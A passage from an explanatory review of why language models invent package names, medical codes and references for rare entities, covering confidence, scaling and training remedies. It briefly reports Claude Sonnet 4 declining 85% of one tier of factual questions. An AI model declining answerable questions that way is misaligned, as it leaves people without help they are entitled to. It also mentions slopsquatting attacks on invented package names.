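The wording of the question may be one reason. Ravikumar suggests that models asked for their confidence in a product suggestion rate how well it suits the user rather than whether it exists. When the prompt mentioned the catalogue of local businesses, Claude's average confidence fell from 67 to 53, while Llama's rose from 75 to 86. More of Claude's suggestions were valid under the new prompt, and Llama's invalid suggestions fell from 12.9% to 1.5%. The new prompt also changed what the models suggested, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wording on confidence.

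A second possibility is that stated confidence depends mainly on the answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, altered Gemma 3 27B's internal activity at individual tokens while it rated its confidence in its answers to trivia questions. Changes at the line break just after an answer shifted the rating, but changes just before the answer did not. Copying activity at the line break from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one also lowered the rating, although the question and answer stayed the same.

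The model therefore seems to evaluate an answer after completing it, store the result and use it later when stating its confidence. The stored evaluation contained information about stated confidence that token probabilities did not. Kumaran and colleagues describe it as a judgment of how well the answer fits the question. An invented account name can fit a question about librepods well, so the project's unfamiliarity may have little effect on the rating. Kumaran and colleagues did not compare rare and common entities, so this explanation remains untested.

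Information about whether an answer is correct may also get lost between a model's internal activity and its output. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) calls this a "readout failure" and reports that small chat models state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are correct. In the experiments on post-training, a simple classifier using Mistral-7B's internal activity distinguished right from wrong answers among those the model was nearly certain of, with an AUROC of about 0.8 both before and after ten rounds of preference training. The information was therefore still there, even though the output probabilities were too high.

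Stated confidence and token probability also measure partly different things. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the two correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, but each helped predict when a model would abstain.

Overconfidence about rare entities may be one case of a more general problem, that models' confidence changes too little as questions get harder. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models were most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones, as they were with toys and films. Such confidence can still rank answers well. In *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model was far more overconfident about the rarest diseases, but its stated confidence was still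 usually higher for correct answers about them than for incorrect ones (AUROC 0.905).

Ni and colleagues trained a small network that used an answer's token probability and the model's own popularity estimates to predict whether the answer was correct. The network classified 79.0% of answers correctly, compared with 77.1% using token probability alone. With popularity figures from Wikipedia and Wikidata in place of the models' estimates, it reached 83.7%, so the models' estimates provided less than a third of the improvement that those figures did.

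## Why identifiers are the hard case for agents

A model's output often contains little sign that an answer is wrong, and this matters most when the answer is an exact string that a program will use. If an agent puts the wrong package name in an install command, the command either fails or installs something else.

A single wrong letter is enough to cause this, and near misses are common. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) studied crates, the packages of the programming language Rust. After excluding cases in which models had mistaken a module (a part of a package) for a crate, they found that 41% of the invented names were only one or two characters away from a real one, often because of a missing hyphen. The exact share is uncertain because the researchers' software may have misread tab characters. Several of the most frequent "inventions" are ordinary Rust names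 with a stray "t" in front, such as "thashset" for HashSet.

The link between a thing and its identifier is also often arbitrary. Python code loads OpenCV, an image-processing library, with "import cv2", but the package to install is opencv-python. Similarly, "import PIL" requires the package Pillow. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) presents a detector for invented package names, and mismatches like these caused most of the detector's mistakes.

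Identifiers usually appear in text less often than other mentions of the things they identify. Every file that uses OpenCV has to import it, but a programmer installs it only once. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) found install commands in only 7% of the output when 16 models wrote code. If the code in training data is similar, import names appear in it far more often than package names.

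An agent may act on an identifier before anyone reads it. A person who asks a chatbot for a package name can look it up before installing it, but an agent with permission to run commands can install the package straight away. Installation can run code from the package.

### Invented package names

Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models recommend packages that don't exist. They collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code from the models. Half of the prompts were questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, and the rest were tasks that a language model wrote from package descriptions. The researchers took package names from install commands and also asked each model which packages its code or the task required. They compared the names with lists from PyPI and npm, the main registries for Python and JavaScript.

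Of the 2.23 million package names, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for three commercial models from OpenAI and 21.7% for open models. Outdated knowledge explains very little of this, since only 0.17% of the distinct invented Python names belonged to packages that PyPI had recently deleted. Another 8.7% matched real JavaScript packages, so some errors came from confusing the two languages.

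Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The first version of the paper, from May 2026, reported that 4.6% to 6.1% of package names were invented. The corrected version, from November, reports 3.63% to 5.02%. For the corrected version, Churilov looked up each suspect name in the live registries twice, at least 12 hours apart, and counted it as invented only if no such package had existed when the model produced it. Churilov also excluded many import names that belong to real packages.

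The gap between open and commercial models has closed, at least among these five. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open one, invented 4.8% of names, which is within the commercial range. But the ranking of the two languages has reversed. In the earlier study, models invented 15.8% of Python names and 21.3% of JavaScript names on average. All five newer models did worse in Python:

| Model | Invented names, Python | Invented names, JavaScript |
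|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.76% | 8.65% |
| GPT-4 | 4.05% | 5.29% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.59% | 4.00% |
| Open models in the earlier study | 13.6–26.1% | 14.9–35.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% |

Churilov compares the lowest rate among the newer models, 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5, with GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%, but the GPT-4 Turbo figure covers only Python. The newer models invented JavaScript names less often than any of the older GPT models, but they invented Python names more often than GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Commercial models have therefore improved only on JavaScript since 2024.

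Churilov suggests that newer models have learned npm's naming conventions better than Python's, which mix several styles and give many packages a different import name. Nobody has tested this explanation.

Different methods may explain part of the reversal. Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked models to list packages, whereas Churilov read names from install commands and import statements. A JavaScript import normally contains the package's own name, but a Python import can use a different name, so a correct import can look like an invention. Churilov used a list of about 1,157 import names to exclude such mismatches, but rarer ones still count as errors. These unlisted mismatches would have to make up roughly half to two thirds of the remaining Python inventions to close the gap between the languages. That seems unlikely, because the listed mismatches made up only 10% to 14% of the inventions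 Churilov first counted.

These choices can still change the results considerably. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the average package hallucination rate for Python across eight models was 24.7%. Also counting modules that come with Python would have raised it to 32.3%.

The figures for the newer models have other weaknesses. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so some models may have trained on them, which would make the rates too low. The rates also exclude the 31.5% of prompts for which GPT-5.4-mini declined or returned no usable code. The models had no tools, whereas an agent can often look a name up.

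Neither study counted package names in training text, so their evidence about frequency is indirect. The task prompts came from the 5,000 most downloaded packages for each language, and the questions were among the most upvoted. An agent working with obscure packages would probably invent names more often.

Within these prompts, the newer models did worse on packages and questions that were popular in 2023 than on those that had been popular earlier. The rates were 5.44% for 2023 and 4.79% for earlier on tasks written from package descriptions, and 3.10% and 2.28% on Stack Overflow questions. This is more likely because people had written less about the 2023 packages than because the packages were too new, since all five models are recent enough to have seen text from 2023. The prompts may also differ in difficulty.

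Packages in the programming language Go are a closer parallel to librepods, because a Go package's name is usually the web address of its repository. In *Secure or Suspect?*, Haque, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked small Qwen models for commands to install Go packages. On prompts based on Stack Overflow questions, the 7-billion-parameter model gave a nonworking address 34% of the time. Most of the invented addresses looked realistic, and many pointed to nonexistent GitHub repositories. These models are much smaller than those behind most commercial agents, so the rate probably doesn't apply to those agents.

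### Medical codes and the wrong kind of frequency

Results on medical codes seem to contradict the idea that models fabricate more when information is rare. SNOMED CT is an international catalogue of clinical terms that gives each concept a numerical code, such as 233604007 for pneumonia. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on hospital discharge summaries with the medical phrases marked, asking for the code of each phrase. Between 13.6% and 19.3% of the codes they returned did not exist in the US edition of the catalogue.

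The researchers then used software to count how often each concept appeared in 100,000 discharge summaries. The correlation between a concept's frequency and its share of invented codes was −0.04. Models invented codes very slightly more often for rarer concepts, but frequency was almost no help in predicting how often they did so.

If frequency in training matters, however, the relevant count is how often a model saw the concept together with its code, and how often the concept appears in discharge summaries doesn't measure that. Abbreviations for routine blood tests, such as MCV and RDW, were among the phrases with the most invented codes. They are common in hospital notes, but the notes give the patient's results, not the SNOMED code for the test, so a model could read about RDW thousands of times without seeing its code.

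Training-data frequency may explain some of the wrong codes. When asked for SNOMED codes for blood tests, GPT-5.2 often gave codes from LOINC, a different catalogue that covers laboratory tests. Some were correct LOINC codes, such as 787-2 for MCV. The model may have given them because its training text pairs blood tests with LOINC codes more often than with SNOMED codes, but the researchers did not test this.

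The correlation may also understate the relationship between invention and frequency in the hospital notes. The usual correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, but in earlier experiments accuracy rose with the logarithm of frequency, and the researchers appear to have used raw counts. Suppose the frequencies of 4,000 concepts follow Zipf's law and the invention rate falls by the same amount with every tenfold increase in frequency. Even with no noise, the correlation between the invention rate and the raw counts would be only −0.38. In this example, a correlation of −0.04 with raw counts would correspond to about −0.10 with their logarithms, which is still weak, so the choice of statistic can explain only part of the result.

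Models also invented codes slightly more often for more specific concepts, with a correlation of 0.09. The researchers suggest that general codes appear more often in training data, but did not check this.

The study therefore doesn't test the frequency account, but it does refute the simpler idea that models are reliable on the codes for concepts that doctors mention often. To test the frequency account directly, researchers could follow Kandpal and colleagues and count the documents in an open training corpus that contain both a concept and its code, then ask a model trained on that corpus for the codes.

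Between 97% and 99% of the distinct nonexistent codes broke SNOMED's formatting rules, nearly always because the last digit was wrong. That digit is a check digit, calculated from the other digits to catch typing errors, so a real code recalled from memory would have had the right one. The models therefore probably assembled these codes from familiar pieces. About 4% of the distinct codes were real but retired, so outdated knowledge played a smaller part.

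### Identifiers that exist but name the wrong thing

Suppose a user asks an agent to extract tables from a PDF. The Python package tabula-py can do this, but code that uses it contains the line "import tabula". If the agent doesn't remember the full package name, it may try to install "tabula".

That package exists, so the installation succeeds. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) describes it as an unrelated program that formats tables as plain text. Its last release was in November 2012. tabula-py's *FAQ* warns that the two packages conflict and tells users to remove tabula before installing tabula-py.

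Camelot, another tool for extracting tables from PDFs, has the same problem. Its package is called camelot-py, and the package named camelot is a configuration library. People confuse the two as well. According to Camelot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, one error message almost always means that the user has installed the wrong package.

A nonexistent name usually produces an error immediately, so an agent can correct itself. A real but wrong name may cause trouble only later, if at all. With tabula, the program soon fails because the function it needs is missing. But a wrong medical code that exists in the catalogue can remain in a patient's record without causing any error.

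Wrong codes of this kind were far more common than nonexistent ones in the SNOMED study. Its results for marked phrases divide as follows:

| Model | Correct code | Real but wrong code | Nonexistent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29.8% | 55.9% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 41.1% | 13.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.8% | 41.9% | 19.3% |

The share of wrong codes is less certain than the share of nonexistent codes, which anyone can check against the catalogue. Some wrong codes were close to the expected answer, such as a general code for a measurement instead of the code for that measurement in blood. The researchers work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing coding system, and they used that system to produce much of the answer key.

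No equally clear breakdown exists for packages. Raj and Sahu report that half of the 179 names their detector flagged already existed on PyPI, and describe them as lookalikes of well-known projects. However, the detector read import statements as well as install commands. Of the 90 flags for existing names, 54 were for pil, faiss, tabula, haystack, camelot or skimage, which are all correct import names for well-known packages. Many of the flags may therefore have come from correct code. The result shows how easily these names could mislead an agent, but it does not show how often models recommend the wrong package.

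Churilov counted only nonexistent names, so recommending tabula, a real package but the wrong one for PDFs, would not have counted as an error. The total rate of wrong package names is therefore likely to be higher than the reported 3.63% to 5.02%.

Anyone can register an unused name on PyPI or npm, including one that models tend to invent, so a nonexistent name can also become a real but wrong one. Registering such a name to trick people into installing a package is called slopsquatting, a term Seth Larson suggested in April 2025, according to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025).

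Churilov checked 2,282 names that the five models had invented in April 2026, and found that people had registered 25 of them within about six months. One was an npm package that contained malware, and npm removed the package. Churilov did not determine whether its creator chose the name because models had invented it. Most of the others were ordinary published packages whose contents Churilov did not inspect, and some people register such names to protect other people.

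### How errors add up over a task

An agent may need many identifiers to finish one task, and a single invented one can be enough to stop it. If each identifier has the same probability p of being invented, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one invention among n identifiers is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At DeepSeek V3.2's rate of 4.8%, ten identifiers give 1 − 0.952¹⁰, or about 39%. The table also shows the lowest and highest rates among the five models:

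| Identifiers | At 3.63% | At 4.8% | At 5.02% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 22% | 23% |
| 10 | 31% | 39% | 40% |
| 20 | 52% | 63% | 64% |
| 50 | 84% | 91% | 92% |

In practice, errors are not independent. The chance of at least one invention in a task would be 4.8% if the ten identifiers were always either all correct or all invented, and 48% if no task ever had more than one invention. The average rate alone doesn't determine where an agent falls between these limits.

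In Churilov's data, inventions appear to cluster to some extent. DeepSeek V3.2 produced about 26,000 package names in 39,969 answers, so ten names correspond to about 15 answers. Since 2.66% of its answers contained an invention, the chance of at least one invention in 15 independent answers is about 33%. This is lower than 39% because some answers contained several invented names or repeated one.

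Errors probably cluster more strongly by subject, since an agent working with one obscure package is likely to need others. Suppose a model invents 30% of identifiers in the tenth of tasks that involve obscure software and 2% in the rest, so that its average rate is still 4.8%. Over ten identifiers, the chance of at least one invention is 97% for the obscure tasks and 18% for the others, or 26% overall. The 39% figure, which applies the average rate to every task, would be too high for most users and far too low for those working with obscure software.

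Trying again doesn't always help either. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to invented packages and repeated each one ten times. The model gave the same invented name all ten times in 43% of cases and never gave it again in 39%. The results would not split this way if every repeat had the same independent chance of producing the invented name. However, in their main experiment, the researchers used almost no randomness when they asked models to list packages. If they did the same here, exact repetition would have been more likely.

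Different models also invent some of the same names. In the earlier study, 81% of distinct invented names each came from only one model. But all five of the newer models invented the same 104 names, and although these were less than 5% of the distinct invented names, they accounted for 42% of all invented mentions (2,699 of 6,363). For these names, a second model may well repeat the first one's mistake.

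Churilov suggests that such errors spread because different companies train on similar public text, in which tutorials often use a package's informal name or import name. If so, models would share a mistake because the wrong string is more common in that text than the correct one. More than half of the 104 names are one character away from a registered package, but this is limited evidence of misspelling because the two registries hold about five million names and many plausible strings resemble one of them.

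Records from working agents are still scarce. Schipper went through a month of transcripts from personal coding agents and found 121 install commands containing 34 distinct package names. Only one name was missing from the registries, and it belonged to a package that Schipper had written but not published, so the agents had invented none of the names. But if each name had an independent 4.8% chance of being invented, a sample of this size would still contain no inventions about 19% of the time.

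## Whether larger models and more exposure close the gap

A developer can try to improve recall of rare facts by building a larger model or by training a model on more text about those facts. Larger models recall rarer facts, and the right kind of extra training has let a small model beat a model fifty times its size on obscure questions. The small model still answered only about a quarter of those questions correctly.

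### Model size and topic frequency in one formula

Smith and colleagues measured the effects of model size and frequency together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The broadest topic, "energy", has 8.6 million papers in the OpenAlex catalogue, and the narrowest, "school dropout prevention in rural areas", has 32. The models produced 8,913 references, and an automated service called SourceVerify looked them up in OpenAlex, Google Scholar and other catalogues.

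A reference's quality, from 0 to 1, is its authenticity multiplied by its relevance to the topic. Authenticity depends on how well the title, authors, year, venue and identifier match a real work. Each field adds its weight if it matches and subtracts it if it contradicts the catalogue. Suppose a reference without a DOI has the right title (weight 0.25), authors (0.20) and journal (0.15) but the wrong year (0.15). Its authenticity is (0.60 − 0.15)/0.75, or 0.6, where 0.75 is the total weight of the four fields.

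The main analysis covers 16 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. All are dense models, which use every parameter for every token. The formula that fitted best was

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of papers on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1.

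For a model with 405 billion parameters and the topic of climate change, with 1.2 million papers, the terms are 3.86 + 2.80 − 5.19 = 1.47, which gives a quality of 0.81. For the topic with 32 papers, the middle term falls to 0.69, the sum to −0.64 and the quality to 0.35. Other sizes give:

| Parameters | Climate change (1.2 million papers) | Rural school dropout prevention (32 papers) |
|---|---|---|
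| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 1.6 trillion | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| 10 trillion | 0.97 | 0.81 |

According to the formula, having ten times as many papers on a topic improves quality about as much as doubling the size of the model. Climate change has about 38,000 times as many papers as the rarest topic, so a model needs about 27 times as many parameters to do as well on the rarest topic as a smaller model does on climate change.

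The models in the last two rows are larger than those used to fit the formula. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model tested, has 1.6 trillion parameters and scored 0.90 on climate change, close to the prediction, but only 0.43 on the rare topic. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Such models generally did worse than the formula predicts from their total size.

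Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rare topic. Their published coefficients give about 33 trillion, and rounding explains little of the difference. Changing the model-size coefficient by its standard error, 0.09, moves the result to 18 trillion or 66 trillion, depending on the direction. Like the earlier extrapolation from the BLOOM models, this estimate is rough, but it suggests that learning rare facts through scaling alone would take very large models.

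The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality across models and topics. Model size alone explains 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 percentage points. Much of the rest comes from differences in training. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32, while Qwen3 8B, with its thinking mode off, averaged 0.05 and used an author named Smith in all 24 topics.

### What a topic's paper count leaves out

Smith and colleagues could not inspect the training text, so they used the number of papers on a topic as a proxy for how often the topic appears in it. That number also reflects how many different papers there are to remember. A thousand new papers on malaria add training text about the disease, but they also add a thousand more references for the model to learn.

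The models also chose which papers to list, so for climate change a model could give the ten most famous out of more than a million. For the rarest topic, ten papers would be almost a third of the 32 in the catalogue. Part of the gap may come from having so few papers to choose from. An agent that needs one particular climate paper can't substitute a more famous one, so a score of 0.81 would greatly overstate how well it would do.

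The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the version with 405 billion parameters. The larger model recalled less-cited papers, but even these had far more citations than most papers.

In a check, SourceVerify agreed with human raters on 94.4% of references. Every error was a failure to confirm a real paper. If obscure papers are harder to confirm, these errors would make the gap between topics look larger than it is. Matthew Smith co-founded the service, and the check excluded Smith's ratings.

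Smith and colleagues explain the formula by interference between stored facts. A network stores more facts than it has independent directions to represent them, so the facts overlap. If the directions are close to random, the typical overlap between two facts is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of dimensions. Quadrupling the dimensions therefore halves the overlap. More mentions strengthen a fact's own signal, and the model recalls the fact when that signal exceeds the interference. The results fit this account but don't rule out others. They also don't show whether a model that gave a wrong reference had stored the right one.

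### Facts that models store but fail to recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tests 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, measuring whether a model has encoded a fact separately from whether it can recall it. To test encoding, the researchers gave the model the Wikipedia article's text up to the point where the answer appears, usually about 100 words, and asked it to complete the sentence. In a second test, they replaced the unfinished sentence with a question. A fact counted as encoded if the model answered correctly more than half the time on either test.

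Four questions tested recall without providing the article's text. Two followed the article's order, for example by asking where the band Oasis played its first gig. The other two reversed it, for example by asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model had to answer correctly more than half the time on all four.

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They still failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts when they answered immediately. With thinking, which means writing out intermediate reasoning before answering, they failed on 11% to 12%. The researchers also compared facts from the most viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least viewed fifth. The results for Gemini 3 Pro were:

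| | Most viewed pages | Least viewed pages | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5 |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21 |
| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 |

With thinking, the model recalled rare facts almost as well as it recalled popular ones without thinking.

In the Gemma 3 family, larger models stored far more facts but did not necessarily recall a greater share of what they had stored. The share of facts not stored at all fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter version to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter version, but the model still couldn't recall many of the newly stored facts. As many as 40% of all facts were stored but couldn't be recalled without thinking.

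The definitions account for part of the contrast between the two gaps. Encoding requires passing only one of two tests, which hides some failures, while recall requires passing all four, which magnifies them. If results on different tests were independent, the recall rates of 84.6% and 63.3% would mean about 96% and 89% on each question, a gap of 7 points. The encoding rates would mean about 93% and 77% on each test, a gap of 16. This calculation exaggerates the effect of the definitions, because a model that passes one test of a fact is more likely to pass the others. Still, the 5-point gap in encoding and the 21-point gap in recall aren't directly comparable. The benefit of thinking is safer evidence, because the definition of recall is the same with and without it.

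#### Why rare Wikipedia facts are still fairly common

The researchers chose Wikipedia partly because developers are likely to prioritize it in training data. Even its least viewed pages probably appear in every major model's training text, and many websites copy them. The researchers also checked the questions with web searches and discarded any fact whose questions failed the check. But some identifiers may appear on only a page or two, so a result of 95% for rare Wikipedia facts doesn't mean models have stored 95% of package names.

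The same test would work for packages. Researchers could give a model a project's documentation up to the words "pip install" and check whether it produces the right name. A model that passed would have encoded the name, but that knowledge would be little help to an agent that has only a user's loose description, and an agent that had the documentation could read the name there.

The order of the words may also matter. GPT-5 recalled 83% of encoded facts when questions followed the article's order and 74% when they reversed it. Reversed questions were no harder when the answers were multiple choice, which suggests that the models had stored the connection but had trouble producing the answer. The address "kavishdevar/librepods" puts the owner first, so an agent that has the project name and needs the owner must recall them in reverse order.

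### How thinking helps recall

It isn't obvious why reasoning should help with single-step questions. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested two explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is that extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers. To test this, they replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. This meaningless text raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on simpler questions about entities.

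Repeating "Let me think." helped more than including it once, so the length mattered. But beyond about 2,000 tokens, more filler worsened results on SimpleQA-Verified, and filler never helped as much as real reasoning.

The other explanation is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to find. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning and removed any that gave away the answer. They then gave the remaining facts to the model with thinking switched off. This short list recovered most of the benefit of thinking, measured by how often at least one of many sampled answers was correct. Since this measure requires only one correct answer among many, an agent benefits only if it can identify the correct one.

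Related facts in a model's reasoning can also mislead it, because the model generates them itself and may invent some. Gekhman and colleagues used a search-enabled model to check every fact in the reasoning, and found that final answers were considerably more likely to be wrong when the reasoning contained an invented fact. Choosing answers whose reasoning contained no invented facts improved accuracy, but this requires an outside source to check the facts.

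A model may know few related facts that could help it recall an arbitrary string such as "kavishdevar". The references collected by Smith and colleagues suggest that thinking can even hurt. With thinking on, their average quality fell from 0.29 to 0.21 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.23 to 0.17 for Qwen3 14B, though it rose from 0.05 to 0.11 for Qwen3 8B. The thinking versions also used different sampling settings, so thinking may not be the only cause.

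### Whether newer models of the same size know more

Small models have improved rapidly at reasoning. If their memory for facts had improved as fast, developers could cover more rare entities without building larger models. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested whether it had, using 1,400 questions about facts such as the founding years of institutions and the work of computer scientists. Li chose questions whose answers a model can't work out from other knowledge.

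Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using a ladder of six increasingly capable models. A question went into the first tier if the smallest model could answer it, into the second if only the next model and those above it could, and so on. No model on the ladder could answer the questions in the seventh tier. Li then tested 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Overall accuracy rose by about 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, but the increase depended heavily on the tier:

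| Tier | Smallest model on the ladder that could answer | Gain per tenfold increase in size (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen3 32B | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen3 235B | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | 7.7 |
| 7 | None | 2.2 |

Gains from model size are small in the first tier because most models already know the answers, and small in the last two because almost no open models are large enough to know them. Accuracy may rise faster at larger sizes. GPT-5.5, whose size is secret, answered 67% of the sixth tier correctly, compared with 16.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro without thinking. In the seventh tier, the best models answered only about 22% to 28% correctly, and some of those answers were lucky guesses.

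Li tested for progress over time by comparing 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, adjusting for size. Accuracy rose by an estimated 0.13 percentage points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33). That is about 1.6 points a year, roughly what a model would gain from being 27% larger. On GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, models of the same size improved by about two points a month.

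So newer models of a given size don't seem to know many more rare facts than older ones, although the upper end of the interval is a gain of about four points a year. Newer models declining more questions could explain part of the flat trend, since Li's scoring gives no credit for declining. Among closed models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, up from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

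*Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), by two independent researchers, found that about 9% of the questions in the first version of Li's paper were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that the code calculated scores differently from the paper's description. Correcting both problems cut Li's estimate of GPT-5.5's size from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that AI agents had helped produce the work in about four days, and agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models. Li later simplified the scoring and removed 89 questions.

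The result on progress over time held up much better. The two researchers repeated the analysis with adjustments for each model's developer and family, without thinking models, and without the open models used to sort the questions. In every version, the estimated change was at most 0.4 points a month in either direction.

The references give mixed evidence on this point. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.45, well below the older Llama 3.1 70B at 0.61, while Gemma 4 31B scored 0.33, above the slightly smaller Gemma 3 27B at 0.22. Individual releases can gain or lose knowledge even if there is little overall trend.

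Li also compared 30 pairs of models with and without thinking. Thinking improved accuracy in 18 of the pairs, and the average gain across all 30 was 2.3 points. The benefit was largest in the third and fourth tiers and disappeared in the seventh. This fits the idea that thinking only helps a model recover facts it has stored.

### Giving models more exposure to rare facts

Adding text about an entity helps only if the text contains the fact in question. Li found that for entities with Wikipedia articles in at least 16 languages, models gave the correct name 73% of the time but the correct founding year only 47% of the time. For entities with articles in five languages or fewer, the figures were 30% and 26%. Fame helped much more with names than with dates, probably because most mentions of a famous bridge omit the year it opened.

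The simplest remedy is to repeat the fact in the training data. In *How to inject knowledge efficiently?*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 137 million to 3 billion parameters on 58 billion tokens of web text. They removed passages that already contained the test facts, then inserted 28,108 facts from Wikidata as short sentences, between 10 and 10,000 times each. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions.

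More copies helped at first, but beyond a certain number retention fell, eventually below that of models that had seen no copies. Lv and colleagues describe this with

retention = a × F^b × e^(−cF)

where F is the number of copies and a, b and c are constants fitted to each model. The F^b term describes learning from repetition, and the exponential term describes the damage from too much of it. Retention is highest at F = b/c copies. Larger models reached that peak with fewer copies, while a larger training corpus raised the number of copies a model could take.

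At 10,000 copies, the models were trained on 281 million formulaic sentences, so the fall may partly reflect general damage from repetitive text. The largest model tested also had only 3 billion parameters, far fewer than current commercial models. The experiment is good evidence that developers can repeat training text too often, but it only weakly indicates how much repetition is too much for a large model.

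#### Varied text instead of copies

Varied wording helped in the earlier experiments, and a method called Active Reading produces much more of it. A model first proposes ways to study a document, such as building a timeline, linking the document to related facts or quizzing itself. It then writes new text using each strategy, and developers train a model on that text.

Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, compared this with simpler methods on Llama 3.1 8B. They took 3,449 obscure questions with answers in Wikipedia and trained the model on the articles that contained the answers. Each method for generating new text produced about 4 billion words:

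| Training on the relevant articles | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Repeating the original text | 16% |
| Paraphrases | 26% |
| Generated questions and answers | 48% |
| Active Reading | 66% |

The untrained model also got 66% right when given the relevant article, but it was a small base model. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a larger model trained to follow instructions, scored 91% with the articles, so answering from memory was still much less accurate than having a stronger model read the articles.

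Lin and colleagues found that the generated questions and answers covered the tested facts slightly better than Active Reading did, so coverage can't explain Active Reading's advantage. Its texts were more varied, which probably helped, although the researchers did not test the effect of variety separately.

The first experiment was also unusually easy in that the relevant articles made up only about 0.1% of Wikipedia. Accuracy dropped substantially when Lin and colleagues added up to 16 times as many articles, which was still less than 2% of Wikipedia. They recovered it by making larger weight updates and mixing in a much larger amount of ordinary pretraining text. During these experiments, some partly trained models gave plausible wrong answers, such as naming Geoffrey Hinton as the winner of an award in the wrong year.

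Applying the method to all of Wikipedia produced a model called WikiExpert-8B. Its accuracy on the full SimpleQA test rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, compared with 17.1% for Llama 3.1 405B and 24.9% for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. It gained only two to four points on two tests with more ordinary questions.

This took 8 trillion tokens of training. The researchers generated a trillion tokens from 6 million articles, or about 170,000 per article. They mixed these with a trillion tokens of ordinary text and trained the model on the mixture four times.

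#### Making common wrong answers less likely

More exposure may not be enough when a model favors a popular wrong answer over the right one. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by applying preference training to base models, pairing the correct answer with a wrong one that the model gives too often. It also uses ordinary next-token prediction on the correct answer, because comparing pairs alone can make the wrong answer less likely without teaching the right one.

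They tested the method on PopQA:

| Model | Before | Ordinary training on the facts | PretrainRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.1% | 30.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 38.5% | 48.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19.4% | not reported | 63.4% |

For the two smaller models, ordinary training on the facts accounts for about two thirds of the gain, and making wrong answers less likely accounts for the rest. But for Llama 3 8B, ordinary training reduced accuracy from 23.7% to 13.4%, while PretrainRL raised it to 50.2%. Training on pairs alone made all the tested models worse on PopQA.

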